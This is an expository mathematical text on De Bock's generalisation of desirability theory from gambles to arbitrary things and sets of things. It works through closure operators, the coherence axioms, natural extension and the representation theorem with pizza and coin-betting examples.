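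Axiom cl3 requires that applying the operator a second time adds nothing new. Suppose that the things are preferences, and that a subject prefers a to b, b to c and c to d. An operator that only linked two neighbouring preferences would add a over c and b over d the first time, but a over d only the second time, so it would violate cl3. De Bock's operator for transitive preferences links chains of any length, so it adds a over d the first time.

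De Bock suggests that if Arthur likes cheese pizza, then every pizza he likes remains desirable when a cheese crust replaces its ordinary one. So if A contains cheese pizza, cl(A) consists of the pizzas in A and their cheese-crust versions. Otherwise, cl(A) = A. For instance, cl({meatballs, cheese}) contains four pizzas. This operator satisfies cl3 because giving a cheese crust to a pizza that already has one changes nothing.

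A set of desirable things D is coherent if it obeys all three rules:

- D1. A_not ∩ D = ∅.
- D2. A_des ⊆ D.
- D3. cl(D) = D.

De Bock proposes that A_not contain only Hawaii and A_des only margherita. Suppose the menu is margherita, cheese, pepperoni, meatballs and Hawaii, each with an ordinary or a cheese crust. If De Bock judges pepperoni and meatballs desirable, the rules add only margherita. If he also judges plain cheese pizza desirable, the rules add the cheese-crust versions of all four, which makes eight desirable pizzas. Ordinary Hawaii can never be desirable, but he can still add Hawaii with a cheese crust, because A_not contains only the ordinary version. If that seems absurd, he has to put the cheese-crust version in A_not too, because no rule excludes pineapple in general.

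There are 1,024 possible sets of these ten pizzas, and 146 of them are coherent. In 128 of the 146, plain cheese pizza is absent and the inference about crusts never applies. Each rule is optional. If A_not and A_des are empty and cl(A) = A for every A, all 1,024 sets are coherent.

### Recovering the gambles

The original theory is the case where T is the set of all gambles on X, and A_not, A_des and posi are as before. De Bock's conference poster shows this case alongside the pizza example, roughly as follows.

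| | Gambles | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|
| T | All bounded real-valued functions on X | All types of pizza |
| Desirable | The subject prefers it to the status quo | Arthur likes it |
| A_not | Gambles that gain in no state | Hawaii |
| A_des | Gambles that lose in no state and gain in at least one | Margherita |
| cl | posi | Adds cheese-crust versions if cheese pizza is present |

We only need to check that posi is a closure operator. Each gamble in A is a positive combination of itself, with coefficient 1, which gives cl1. A larger set has at least as many positive combinations, which gives cl2. A positive combination of positive combinations is again a positive combination, which gives cl3. The set posi(∅) is empty because the definition of posi requires every sum to have at least one term. If we allowed the empty sum, whose value is zero, posi(D) would always contain the zero gamble and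 no D could satisfy both D1 and D3.

With these choices, D1 to D3 are the same as the earlier rules for gambles. Miranda and Zaffalon's *Nonlinear desirability theory* had already replaced adding and rescaling with a closure operator, but it still dealt with gambles rather than arbitrary things.

Several features of the theory of gambles are also lost in the general theory. For gambles, preferring f to g was the same as finding f − g desirable, but pizzas can't be subtracted. De Bock may know that Arthur likes both pepperoni and meatballs without knowing which he likes more, and if he found out, he couldn't record it in D. (The preferences themselves can serve as the things, as in the example of a, b, c and d.) Without subtraction there are no buying and selling prices, and so no lower previsions or credal sets. Conditioning on an event means calling off a bet in some of the states, which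 pizzas don't have. The poster lists conditioning among the parts of the theory that still work, but in the long version of the paper De Bock is more careful, and thinks that extending it to arbitrary things "seems impossible" unless they have enough structure.

### When coherence is possible

Some choices of A_not, A_des and cl leave no coherent set at all. Suppose that margherita and cheese pizza are both in A_des, and that A_not contains margherita with a cheese crust. No pizza is in both sets, yet the inference about crusts leads from the first set into the second. The general condition is that

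a coherent set of desirable things exists if and only if cl(A_des) ∩ A_not = ∅.

To prove this, suppose first that some D is coherent. It contains A_des by D2, so cl(A_des) ⊆ cl(D) by cl2, and cl(D) = D by D3. Hence cl(A_des) lies inside D, which by D1 has nothing in common with A_not. For the other direction, suppose that cl(A_des) and A_not are disjoint, and let D = cl(A_des). This set satisfies D1 by assumption, D2 because of cl1, and D3 because of cl3. ∎

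For gambles the condition holds, because posi(A_des) is just A_des.

### Natural extension

Now let A be the set of things that the subject herself judges desirable. As before, the natural extension of A is the smallest coherent set that contains it.

If cl(A ∪ A_des) ∩ A_not = ∅, then cl(A ∪ A_des) is the natural extension of A. Otherwise, no coherent set contains A.

The proof is nearly the same. Let D be any coherent set that contains A. By D2 it contains A ∪ A_des, so by cl2 and D3 it contains all of cl(A ∪ A_des). If cl(A ∪ A_des) includes something from A_not, then so does D, which contradicts D1, and therefore no such D exists. If it includes nothing from A_not, it is coherent itself: D1 holds by assumption, D2 by cl1 and D3 by cl3. It contains A, again by cl1, and we have just seen that every other coherent set containing A includes it. ∎

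The existence condition is the special case in which A is empty. Campbell-Moore's test for gambles is another special case, except that it only requires checking whether the zero gamble is present. This shortcut works because gambles can be added to their reverses. Pizzas, for example, have no reverses, so in general one has to check all of A_not.

A thing can be impossible to desire coherently without being in A_not. Let A_des contain only margherita, and let A_not contain only margherita with a cheese crust. Coherent sets exist, but none contains cheese pizza, because cheese pizza and margherita together imply margherita with a cheese crust. Adding cheese pizza to A_not would not change which sets are coherent.

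Sets of the form cl(A ∪ A_des) appear in the proof of De Bock's main theorem, but De Bock does not state the formula for natural extension as a result and says only that such a notion should be "rather straightforward" to develop. The same construction is useful for models that also record indifference. *Conditioning and AGM-like belief change in the Desirability-Indifference framework* (2025) and the later paper by Coussement and colleagues both start from a background model, a set of statements that the subject accepts regardless of what she knows about the matter at hand. They add her own statements to this set and take the closure of the result.

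### What several coherent sets have in common

If D₁ and D₂ are coherent, then so is their intersection, and the same is true of any non-empty family of coherent sets, even an infinite one. Let E be the intersection of such a family. No member of the family contains anything from A_not, so E doesn't either. Every member contains A_des, so E does too. For D3, take any member D of the family. Since E ⊆ D, we have cl(E) ⊆ cl(D) = D. This holds for every member, so cl(E) ⊆ E, and cl1 supplies the reverse inclusion. ∎

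For example, if several of Arthur's friends each have a coherent set of beliefs about his tastes, the pizzas they all agree on form a coherent set. Someone who trusts all the friends equally could adopt that set as a cautious summary.

A union of coherent sets may not be coherent. If one friend's set is {margherita, meatballs}, and another's consists of margherita and cheese pizza with both kinds of crust, then the union contains cheese pizza and meatballs but not meatballs with a cheese crust, so it breaks D3. To pool the friends' opinions, one has to take the closure of the union, which may contain something from A_not even though each friend's set is coherent.

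The result about intersections also lets us describe the natural extension as the intersection of all the coherent sets that contain A, which is how De Bock introduces it. This intersection is coherent, contains A and lies inside every other coherent set that does, so it equals cl(A ∪ A_des). What the subject can derive from her judgements is therefore exactly what she would believe however she completed them. The two descriptions agree because a rule of the form "if these are desirable, so is that" still holds when we intersect the sets that obey it.

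### Where to put the things that are always desirable

Axiom cl4 is not part of the usual definition of a closure operator, and *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation* (de Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock, 2023) does not assume it. The paper has no separate set A_des. Instead, the things that are always desirable are those in Cl(∅), which may be non-empty, where Cl is the paper's closure operator, written this way here to distinguish the two operators. A set D is coherent in the paper's sense if Cl(D) = D and D contains nothing forbidden.

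One can translate between the two conventions. Starting from De Bock's A_des and cl, define

Cl(A) = cl(A ∪ A_des).

If Cl(D) = D, then D contains A_des by cl1, so D ∪ A_des = D and cl(D) = D. Conversely, if D contains A_des and cl(D) = D, then Cl(D) = cl(D ∪ A_des) = cl(D) = D. The coherent sets are therefore the same. To construct A_des and cl from Cl instead, let A_des = Cl(∅), cl(∅) = ∅, and cl(D) = Cl(D) for every nonempty D. This also leaves the coherent sets unchanged.

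For gambles, the second convention uses the operator posi(A ∪ A_des), whereas De Bock uses posi(A). In the pizza example, Cl(∅) = {margherita}. If cheese pizza were also in A_des, Cl(∅) would contain four pizzas, because it includes the consequences of A_des as well as A_des itself.

The second convention is tidier, since the natural extension of a consistent A is just Cl(A). It also matches logic, where a tautology follows from no premises. In the paper on desirable things, De Bock favours the first convention because the second is less intuitive and can't express anything more. On this view, declaring some things desirable from the outset is not an inference, and it is clearer to keep it separate from the inference operator. The first convention also makes it easier to vary the assumptions, because the two versions of A_des for gambles, with and without the requirement of a positive infimum,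 share the same posi but would each need a different Cl.

### Is the theory too general?

A theory that applies equally to gambles and pizzas may seem to have no content. De Bock raised this objection in a 2023 conference talk. After introducing things and their desirability, he described the theory on a slide as "very general, but also very silly", with no mathematics in it. His next slides gave the three rules and the axioms for cl.

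The objection is right about T and desirability on their own, because a set whose elements may or may not have some property supports no conclusions. The rules do support some, but the results proved above are not deep. Each proof takes a few lines and uses only cl1 to cl3, and de Cooman and colleagues treat such facts as standard order theory. The rules alone also don't determine what anyone should believe. In any application, that depends on the choice of A_not, A_des and cl, and whoever makes that choice has to defend it. Theorems about closure operators cannot provide this defence. They cannot show that Arthur would enjoy a cheese crust, for example, and they cannot replace the argument about linear utility that was used to defend posi for gambles.

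Replacing gambles with arbitrary things shows more clearly which results depend on which assumptions. Natural extension, the consistency test and the coherence of intersections hold for any closure operator, not just the one that generates convex cones. Someone who rejects linear utility can therefore keep all three, but has to reconsider prices and credal sets, because their construction above relied on adding and rescaling gambles.

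De Bock acknowledges that this generality can lead to "rather untransparent axiomatisations", because a single operator has to contain everything specific to the subject matter. For example, two principles about crusts and three about toppings would all have to go into one cl, whose definition might be hard to read or to justify piece by piece. De Bock suggests looking for ways to use several operators at once, or to add further axioms alongside a single one.

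The framework also has limits, which is further evidence that it is not empty. Intersections of coherent sets are always coherent, so no choice of A_not, A_des and cl can impose a requirement that intersection does not preserve. Suppose we require a subject to have a preference between any two different drinks. One person who prefers tea to coffee and another who prefers coffee to tea can both meet this requirement, but the intersection of their preferences contains neither comparison. For the same reason, the framework cannot require a set of gambles to be maximal. Nor can it express that Arthur likes pepperoni or meatballs on his pizza, but De Bock has forgotten which. One coherent set might contain only the pepperoni pizza and another only the meatball pizza, so their intersection would contain neither. To record what De Bock remembers, we need a model whose basic judgements are about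 sets of things.

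## How can a model say that at least one of several things is desirable?

De Bock remembers that Arthur liked one of the two pizzas on a restaurant's menu, pepperoni and olives or chicken and olives, but not which one. Putting either pizza in D might be a mistake, and leaving both out would lose the information that Arthur liked one of them.

Let us call a set of things desirable if it contains at least one desirable thing. De Bock can then judge that {pepperoni and olives, chicken and olives} is a desirable set, and he is still right if Arthur happens to like both. The new model, K, is a collection of desirable sets. If De Bock also believes that Arthur likes pepperoni and meatballs, he can write

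K = { {pepperoni}, {meatballs}, {pepperoni and olives, chicken and olives} }.

A set with one element expresses an ordinary judgement, since {pepperoni} contains a desirable pizza only if pepperoni is desirable. Like D, K need not be complete, and the subject is undecided about the sets she leaves out of it.

Every element of a set of desirable things is desirable, but a desirable set of things may have only one desirable element. In the teaching slides *Non-binary preference*, de Cooman (2022) writes the desirability of a set as statements joined by "or": this gamble is desirable, or that one is, and so on. K is then a list of these "or" statements, all of which the subject believes. Desirable sets first appeared in work on choice functions, where *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2019) allowed only finite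 sets of vectors.

### What a list of desirable sets can express

Let the things be propositions, and call a proposition desirable if it is true. Suppose De Bock knows that at least two of the propositions p₁, p₂ and p₃ are true, but not which two. He can express this by listing the three pairs:

K = { {p₁, p₂}, {p₂, p₃}, {p₁, p₃} }.

If at least two of the three propositions are true, at most one is false, so every pair contains a true one. Conversely, if every pair contains a true one, at most one is false, so at least two are true. The same method works for larger numbers. To express that at least k of n things are desirable, one lists every set of n − k + 1 of them and states that each set contains at least one desirable thing. For three out of five, this gives the ten sets of three.

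Desirable sets also make it possible to require a subject to have a preference between tea and coffee, which the simpler model could not do. If the things are preferences, she can put {tea over coffee, coffee over tea} in K.

But K cannot express that exactly one of two things is desirable. Every set in K still contains a desirable thing if more things turn out to be desirable, so K cannot rule out that Arthur likes both olive pizzas. De Bock also cannot record in K that Arthur dislikes a pizza. He would have to put that pizza in A_not, which is meant for general rules, not particular pieces of information.

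De Bock can know that one of two pizzas is desirable to Arthur without knowing which, because he has forgotten which one Arthur likes. It is less clear how this works for gambles, whose desirability depends on the subject's own preferences. De Bock and de Cooman interpret such a judgement as partial information about a strict preference ordering that may itself be unknown or unspecified. Suppose the subject is certain that a coin is biased, but has no idea in which direction. Writing the payoff for heads first, she can judge {(1, −1), (−1, 1)} to be a desirable set, because she would want one of these even bets if she knew the direction of the bias, though she is not ready to take either now. This judgement is informative because it excludes a fair coin, which a set D that contains neither bet does not do, even if one might object that a preference she would have with better information is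 not yet hers.

### The five axioms

The three rules for things have consequences for sets of things. De Bock calls K coherent if it satisfies five axioms, in which a selection from a collection of sets is a set formed by picking one thing from each of them:

- K1. ∅ ∉ K. The empty set is not desirable.
- K2. If A ∈ K and A ⊆ B, then B ∈ K. A desirable set remains desirable when we add things to it.
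- K3. If A ∈ K, then A \ A_not ∈ K. A desirable set remains desirable when we remove the things that may never be desirable.
- K4. {t} ∈ K for every t in A_des. Each thing that must always be desirable forms a desirable set by itself.
- K5. Let 𝒜 be a non-empty collection of sets from K. If we choose a thing t_S from cl(S) for every selection S from 𝒜, then the set of all the chosen things t_S is in K.

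K1 and K2 follow from the meaning of a desirable set alone. The empty set contains nothing desirable, and if A contains a desirable thing, so does every set that includes A. K2 applies even when the added thing is unwelcome. If {pepperoni} is in K, then so is {pepperoni, Hawaii}. The second judgement is only that at least one of the two is desirable, which can be true even if Hawaii is not. It is therefore weaker than the first, just as "it is Monday or Tuesday" is weaker than "it is Monday".

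K3 implements the rule that nothing in A_not is desirable. Suppose De Bock remembers that Arthur enjoyed either a Hawaii or a tuna pizza. Since Hawaii is in A_not, the tuna must be desirable, so K3 puts {tuna} in K. Together, K1 and K3 ensure that no desirable set consists entirely of things in A_not, since removing them would leave the empty set, which K1 excludes.

K4 implements the rule that everything in A_des is desirable. Together with K2, it requires K to include every set that contains margherita. On the earlier menu of ten pizzas, 512 of the 1,024 sets contain margherita, and they form the smallest coherent K, which describes a subject with no opinions of her own. De Cooman and colleagues show that the smallest coherent K always consists of the sets that contain at least one thing whose desirability follows from the rules alone.

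De Bock's list of three desirable sets is therefore not yet coherent. For example, it lacks {margherita} and {pepperoni, meatballs}. The list is an initial assessment that the axioms extend, like the few gambles from which a subject's natural extension starts.

### Selections, and reasoning by cases

K5 implements the inference rule that if all the things in a set are desirable, so are all the things in its closure. We cannot apply this rule directly to a desirable set, because it may have only one desirable element. We first need a set whose elements are all desirable, and selections provide one.

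Suppose De Bock judges two sets to be desirable:

A₁ = {pepperoni, meatballs} and A₂ = {pepperoni, cheese}.

We form a selection by picking one pizza from A₁ and one from A₂, which we can do in four ways. The last column of the table shows a choice of t_S for each selection, using the rule that if Arthur likes cheese pizza, every pizza he likes remains desirable with a cheese crust.

| Pick from A₁ | Pick from A₂ | Selection S | Chosen thing t_S |
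|---|---|---|---|
| pepperoni | pepperoni | {pepperoni} | pepperoni |
| pepperoni | cheese | {pepperoni, cheese} | pepperoni |
| meatballs | pepperoni | {meatballs, pepperoni} | pepperoni |
| meatballs | cheese | {meatballs, cheese} | meatballs with cheese crust |

A₁ contains a pizza that Arthur likes, and so does A₂. If we happen to pick a pizza he likes from each, the resulting selection contains only pizzas he likes. At least one of the four selections is therefore entirely desirable, although De Bock doesn't know which. Everything in the closure of that selection is desirable, including the thing in the last column of its row. So the last column contains at least one desirable pizza, whichever row is the right one, and K5 puts

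{pepperoni, meatballs with cheese crust}

in K. One can check this without selections. If Arthur doesn't like pepperoni, he must like meatballs, because of A₁, and cheese, because of A₂. He then likes meatballs with a cheese crust too.

The argument is the same for any collection 𝒜 of desirable sets. Each set in 𝒜 contains a desirable thing, so some selection S consists only of desirable things. Everything in cl(S) is then desirable, including t_S, so the set of all the chosen things t_S contains a desirable thing. Campbell-Moore describes this for gambles as going through the possible reasons why each set is desirable. If a set B contains a desirable gamble whichever elements make the original sets desirable, we can conclude that B is desirable, even if we don't know which gamble in it is desirable.

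Other choices of t_S lead to other conclusions. Every conclusion includes pepperoni, because nothing else follows from the selection {pepperoni}. The selection {meatballs, cheese} allows four choices: meatballs, cheese, and either with a cheese crust. If we choose pepperoni whenever possible, the first two choices only give back A₁ and A₂, but a cheese pizza with a cheese crust gives a second new conclusion. The rule about margherita gives a third. If Arthur doesn't like pepperoni, he likes cheese, and since he always likes margherita, he also likes margherita with a cheese crust. To derive this from K5, we add {margherita} to 𝒜.

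One or more uncertain judgements can lead to a definite conclusion. Suppose De Bock remembers that Arthur liked a cheese pizza, but not whether it had a cheese crust. The desirable set contains both versions of the pizza, and each selection from it contains one. If Arthur liked the ordinary version, the rule about crusts implies that he likes the cheese-crust version too. We can therefore choose the cheese-crust version in both cases, so by K5 the set containing only that version is in K.

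K5 can also rule out cases. In an example from the previous section, A_des contains only margherita and A_not contains only margherita with a cheese crust, so Arthur cannot like plain cheese pizza without breaking the rules. If {cheese, pepperoni} is a desirable set, we would expect {pepperoni} to be one too, but K3 doesn't imply this directly, because cheese is not in A_not. We can derive it by first applying K5 to {cheese, pepperoni} and {margherita}. From the selection {cheese, margherita} we choose margherita with a cheese crust, and from {pepperoni, margherita} we choose pepperoni. These two choices form a desirable set, and K3 lets us remove the margherita with a cheese crust, which leaves {pepperoni}. Campbell-Moore's version of the inference for gambles includes this step, so one can ignore any combination of picks that no coherent subject could desire together.

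For gambles, cl is the positive hull, so t_S may be any positive combination of the gambles picked. Suppose the subject knows that each of two coins is biased, but not in which direction. She is willing to call two sets desirable, one with the even bets on heads and on tails for the first coin, and one with the same bets for the second coin. Let the states be HH, HT, TH and TT, with the first coin's result written first. Then

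A₁ = { (1, 1, −1, −1), (−1, −1, 1, 1) } and A₂ = { (1, −1, 1, −1), (−1, 1, −1, 1) }.

Adding the two picks in each of the four cases gives

{ (2, 0, 0, −2), (0, 2, −2, 0), (0, −2, 2, 0), (−2, 0, 0, 2) }.

By K5, at least one of these four gambles is desirable. Each is an even bet on one pair of results against the opposite pair, such as two heads against two tails. De Bock and de Cooman's 2019 axioms include an earlier form of K5 that combines exactly two sets in this way. De Bock and de Cooman justify it by the same argument, that one of the pairs picked must consist of two desirable vectors.

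There are eight ways to pick one proposition from each of the three pairs, but they produce only four different selections, namely the three pairs themselves and the set of all three propositions. Every selection contains at least two propositions, so if T also contains compound propositions and cl is logical deduction, we can choose for each selection the conjunction of two of its elements. K5 then puts the set {p₁ and p₂, p₂ and p₃, p₁ and p₃} in K, which expresses the original information more directly.

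K5 allows 𝒜 to be infinite, and Campbell-Moore objects to this. A person may be unable to consider infinitely many sets at once, or to make infinitely many suppositions, so Campbell-Moore's own axiom for gambles combines only finitely many sets. The derivation of K5 above does not depend on the size of 𝒜, except that an infinite collection may require the axiom of choice to pick a desirable thing from every set. If every set in 𝒜 contains a desirable thing, then so does the set of chosen things, whether or not anyone can work through all the cases. The objection is stronger if K is supposed to contain only conclusions the subject could reach herself. De Bock also studies weaker forms of K5, which are sufficient under conditions that a later section explains.

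### When there is no inference rule

If cl(S) = S for every S, no judgement about one thing has consequences for another. K5 should then have no effect, although it still combines several desirable sets into a new one. De Bock proves that every such set already follows from K2.

Let 𝒜 be a non-empty collection of sets from K, choose a t_S from each selection S, and let B be the set of chosen things. We show that B includes one of the sets in 𝒜 entirely. Suppose it does not. Then each set in 𝒜 has an element outside B, and picking such an element from each set gives a selection S* that has nothing in common with B. But t_S* belongs to S*, since cl(S*) = S*, and it belongs to B, since B contains all the chosen things. This is a contradiction, so B includes some A in 𝒜. As A is in K, K2 puts B in K as well. ∎

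In the pepperoni example, without the rule about crusts, we can choose only meatballs or cheese from {meatballs, cheese}. The result then includes A₁ or A₂, so we learn nothing new.

### Sets of desirable things as a special case

Every set of desirable things D can be turned into a collection of desirable sets. If the subject believes that everything in D is desirable, then every set that shares an element with D is desirable for her. These sets form

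K_D = { A ⊆ T : A ∩ D ≠ ∅ }.

For example, if D = {margherita, pepperoni}, then K_D consists of all sets that contain margherita or pepperoni or both. The two kinds of coherence agree:

K_D is coherent if and only if D is coherent.

Suppose first that D is coherent. The empty set shares no element with D, which gives K1. If A shares an element with D, so does every superset of A, which gives K2. For K3, let t be in both A and D. By D1, t is not in A_not, so it remains when we remove A_not from A. For K4, every t in A_des is in D by D2, so {t} is in K_D. For K5, let 𝒜 be a non-empty collection of sets from K_D. Each set shares an element with D, and picking one such element from each gives a selection S* ⊆ D. By cl2 and D3, cl(S*) ⊆ cl(D) = D, so the chosen thing t_S* is in D. The set of all chosen things therefore shares an element with D, as K5 requires.

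Now suppose that K_D is coherent. A thing t is in D exactly when {t} is in K_D. If D contained some t from A_not, then K3 would put the empty set in K_D, which K1 forbids, so D1 holds. D2 follows from K4. For D3, let t be in cl(D). Then D is not empty, because cl(∅) = ∅ by cl4. Consider the collection of all single-element sets {s} with s in D. They are all in K_D, and since each of them allows only one pick, the only selection from the collection is D itself. We may choose t from cl(D), so K5 puts {t} in K_D, and t is in D. Hence cl(D) ⊆ D, and cl1 gives the reverse inclusion. ∎

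### What the single-element sets leave out

We can also go in the opposite direction. For any K, let

D_K = { t ∈ T : {t} ∈ K }

be the set of things that K identifies individually as desirable. If K is coherent, so is D_K. The second half of the proof above shows this as well, because it applies the axioms only to single-element sets. It follows that a coherent K exists under the same condition as a coherent D, namely that cl(A_des) and A_not have nothing in common. If D is coherent, then K_D is an example of a coherent K, and if K is coherent, then D_K is an example of a coherent D.

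Going from D to K_D and back loses no information, since the single-element sets in K_D are exactly those whose element is in D. Information is usually lost, however, in going from K to D_K. If we extend De Bock's memories of Arthur to the smallest coherent K, then D_K contains margherita, pepperoni and meatballs, but neither of the olive pizzas. The set with the two olive pizzas therefore shares no element with D_K, so turning D_K back into a collection of desirable sets does not recover it. With the two-of-three propositions and no inference rule, D_K is empty, so all the information is lost.

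By K2, every set that shares an element with D_K is in K, so the collection we get back is always a subset of K. It is all of K only if every desirable set contains some t for which {t} is in K. *Desirable Sets of Things and Their Logic* (de Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock, 2023) calls such a K conjunctive, because it amounts to a list of things that are all desirable. The conjunctive coherent models are exactly those of the form K_D with D coherent.

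A K that is not conjunctive can still be built from ones that are. Suppose De Bock considers two possibilities:

D₁ = {margherita, pepperoni and olives} and D₂ = {margherita, chicken and olives}.

D₁ and D₂ are both coherent, but their intersection contains only margherita. A set belongs to both K_D₁ and K_D₂ if it contains margherita or both olive pizzas. The intersection of K_D₁ and K_D₂ therefore includes {pepperoni and olives, chicken and olives}, but neither {pepperoni and olives} nor {chicken and olives}. This intersection is also coherent, because intersection preserves K1 to K5. De Bock's main theorem is that every coherent K is an intersection of this kind, possibly of infinitely many collections K_D.

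## Why can every such model be built from plain sets of desirable things?

Let 𝒟 be a non-empty family of coherent sets of desirable things. We call its members candidates, because each is a possible answer to the question of which things are desirable. The family determines a collection of desirable sets:

K_𝒟 = the intersection of the collections K_D, for all D in 𝒟.

A set A belongs to K_𝒟 exactly when every candidate has an element in common with A. De Bock's main theorem is that there are no other coherent models:

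A collection K of desirable sets is coherent if and only if K = K_𝒟 for some non-empty family 𝒟 of coherent sets of desirable things.

De Bock interprets K_𝒟 as the belief that at least one candidate contains only desirable things, though the subject need not know which one. By the theorem, anyone who obeys axioms K1 to K5 reasons as if she had some candidates in mind and accepted only what they all support, even though the axioms do not mention candidates.

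De Cooman and colleagues go further and assume an "actual (but unknown)" set that contains exactly the desirable things. This assumption suits Arthur's tastes in pizza better than a subject's attitudes to gambles, which may be unsettled. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns only which sets K contains.

It also shows that the list of axioms is complete. If every K_D with D coherent satisfies a sixth axiom, and intersection preserves that axiom, then every coherent K already satisfies it, so adding it changes nothing.

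Similar theorems existed for more specific models. For example, *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders* (2020) characterises the choice rules that come from taking a set of preference orderings and choosing the options that are maximal in at least one of them.

### From judgements to candidates

The proof constructs the candidates from the subject's judgements. Let 𝒜 be a collection of sets that she judges desirable.

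1. Form every selection S from 𝒜, by picking one thing from each set.
2. Add the things that must always be desirable, and take the closure, which gives cl(S ∪ A_des).
3. Discard the result if it contains anything from A_not.

We write 𝒟_𝒜 for the family that remains. In the earlier example, De Bock judged two sets desirable, A₁ = {pepperoni, meatballs} and A₂ = {pepperoni, cheese}. With margherita in A_des and Hawaii in A_not, the four selections give the following results.

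| Selection S | cl(S ∪ A_des) |
|---|---|
| {pepperoni} | margherita, pepperoni |
| {pepperoni, cheese} | margherita, pepperoni, cheese, and all three with a cheese crust |
| {meatballs, pepperoni} | margherita, meatballs, pepperoni |
| {meatballs, cheese} | margherita, meatballs, cheese, and all three with a cheese crust |

None of them contains Hawaii, so all four are candidates. We can check any set of pizzas against the table. The set {pepperoni, meatballs with cheese crust} is desirable, because three candidates contain pepperoni and the last one contains meatballs with a cheese crust. The judgements don't imply that {pepperoni} is desirable, because the last candidate lacks pepperoni. Both of De Bock's judgements would still be true if Arthur liked meatballs and cheese but not pepperoni.

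K5 does not directly provide this negative answer. It lets one derive more and more desirable sets by choosing things from closures, but failing to derive {pepperoni} does not prove that it is underivable. A single candidate without pepperoni is enough to prove that {pepperoni} cannot be derived.

Two of the four candidates, those from {pepperoni, cheese} and {meatballs, pepperoni}, are redundant because they contain both margherita and pepperoni, so any set that shares an element with {margherita, pepperoni} also shares one with each of them. A set is therefore desirable if it contains margherita, or if it contains pepperoni and at least one of the other five pizzas in the last row. On the menu of ten pizzas, 760 of the 1,024 sets are desirable, compared with 512 before De Bock had given any judgement.

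We discarded no candidate here, but in the earlier example of the Hawaii or tuna pizza, we have to discard the result of picking Hawaii. That leaves {margherita, tuna} as the only candidate, so {tuna} is desirable, as K3 also implied.

### The proof

The "if" half of the theorem follows from two facts in the previous section: K_D is coherent whenever D is, and intersection preserves K1 to K5.

For the "only if" half, let K be coherent and let 𝒜 be any collection of sets from K. We prove three claims:

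- Every candidate in 𝒟_𝒜 is coherent and has an element in common with every set in 𝒜.
- If a set B has an element in common with every candidate in 𝒟_𝒜, then B is in K.
- 𝒟_𝒜 is not empty.

The theorem follows by taking 𝒜 to be K itself. Then K is a subset of K_𝒟, where 𝒟 = 𝒟_K, by the first claim, and K_𝒟 is a subset of K by the second.

**Candidates are coherent and fit the judgements.** Let D = cl(S ∪ A_des) be a candidate. D contains nothing from A_not, since we discarded the sets that do, so it is coherent by the earlier argument about natural extension. For each set A in 𝒜, S contains the thing we picked from A, and so does D by cl1.

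We need a stronger form of K5, because K5 lets us choose a thing t_S only from cl(S), but candidates also contain the consequences of A_des. In the stronger form, if we choose t_S from cl(S ∪ A_des) for every selection S from 𝒜, the set of chosen things is still in K.

To show this, we add the set {t} to 𝒜 for every t in A_des. These sets are in K by K4. A selection from the enlarged collection must pick t from each {t}, so it has the form S ∪ A_des, where S is a selection from 𝒜. We have already chosen a thing from the closure of S ∪ A_des, so we can apply K5. Different selections S may give the same S ∪ A_des, in which case K5 uses only one of the things we chose for them. K2 lets us add the others afterwards.

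K5 also requires a non-empty collection. The enlarged collection is empty only if 𝒜 and A_des are both empty. In that case, the only selection is the empty set, whose closure is empty by cl4, so we cannot choose a t_S and there is nothing to prove.

**Every set that shares an element with each candidate is in K.** Let B be such a set. For each selection S from 𝒜, we choose an element t_S of cl(S ∪ A_des). If cl(S ∪ A_des) is a candidate, we choose t_S from the elements it shares with B. If we discarded cl(S ∪ A_des), we choose t_S from its elements in A_not. By the stronger form of K5, the set of all the t_S is in K. K3 lets us remove the ones in A_not, and those that remain belong to B. K2 then lets us add the rest of B, so B is in K.

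**There is at least one candidate.** Suppose we had discarded every selection. All the chosen things t_S would then be in A_not. The set of chosen things would still be in K, and K3 would reduce it to the empty set, which K1 forbids. ∎

The proof relies mainly on K5, which combines all the selections into one desirable set. K3 then removes what came from the impossible selections. K5 already assumes a lot, since it quantifies over every selection from a collection of any size, and a selection is most of what we need to construct a candidate. This perhaps makes the "only if" half less surprising, though De Bock calls it "much more surprising" than the other. If K5 covered only finite collections, we could not take 𝒜 = K when K is infinite. Campbell-Moore, who prefers the finite version for gambles, points out that some models satisfy it without being of the form K_𝒟.

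Both halves also use the axiom of choice, which allows us to pick an element from each of infinitely many non-empty sets without a rule for picking. In the "if" half, we pick an element of D from every set in 𝒜 to prove that K_D satisfies K5. In the "only if" half, we pick a t_S for every selection, and there may be infinitely many selections. The axiom is unnecessary if we can number the things in T, as we can with pizzas, because we can then pick the eligible thing with the lowest number. We can't number all gambles, even with only one state, because there are as many of them as there are real numbers.

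### Natural extension for desirable sets

The three claims hold for every collection 𝒜 of sets from a coherent K, so they also tell us how to extend a subject's initial judgements:

If 𝒟_𝒜 is not empty, the collection K_𝒟 with 𝒟 = 𝒟_𝒜 is the natural extension of 𝒜, the smallest coherent collection that contains it. If 𝒟_𝒜 is empty, no coherent collection contains 𝒜.

Suppose first that 𝒟_𝒜 is not empty. Its candidates are coherent, so K_𝒟 is coherent by the "if" half of the theorem, and it contains 𝒜 by the first claim. By the second claim, it is a subset of every coherent K that contains 𝒜. If 𝒟_𝒜 is empty, no such K exists, by the third claim. ∎

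When every set in 𝒜 has a single element, there is only one selection, so the only possible candidate is cl(A ∪ A_des), where A is the set of those elements. This is the earlier formula for the natural extension of a set of things.

In 2018, De Bock and de Cooman defined natural extension for finite sets of gambles, using a formula that generates the desirable sets. As Campbell-Moore describes it, one adds the compulsory gambles as single-element sets, forms positive combinations across the sets, removes gambles that can never gain, and adds every set that contains one of the results. For a finite assessment, the candidates give the same answers, but they provide a test that one can apply to any given set B.

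They also provide a simple criterion for consistency. Judgements of the form "at least one of these is desirable" are consistent exactly when one can pick a thing from each set so that the picks are consistent as ordinary judgements. Suppose a subject thinks a coin is heavily biased but does not know in which direction. With the payoff for heads first, she judges {(2, −3), (−3, 2)} to be a desirable set. She also accepts (3, −2) and (−2, 3). Any two of these three judgements are consistent, but all three together are not. If she picks (2, −3) from the set, adding (−2, 3) gives the zero gamble. If she picks (−3, 2), adding (3, −2) also gives zero, so neither pick is consistent with her other judgements. The desirable set requires the probability of heads to be above 3/5 or below 2/5, while the other two judgements require it to be between these numbers.

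### Different families for the same model

The family that represents K is usually not unique. In the pizza example, two of the four candidates give the same K as all four. But there is always a largest family, made up of every coherent D such that K is a subset of K_D. De Bock writes it as **D**(K).

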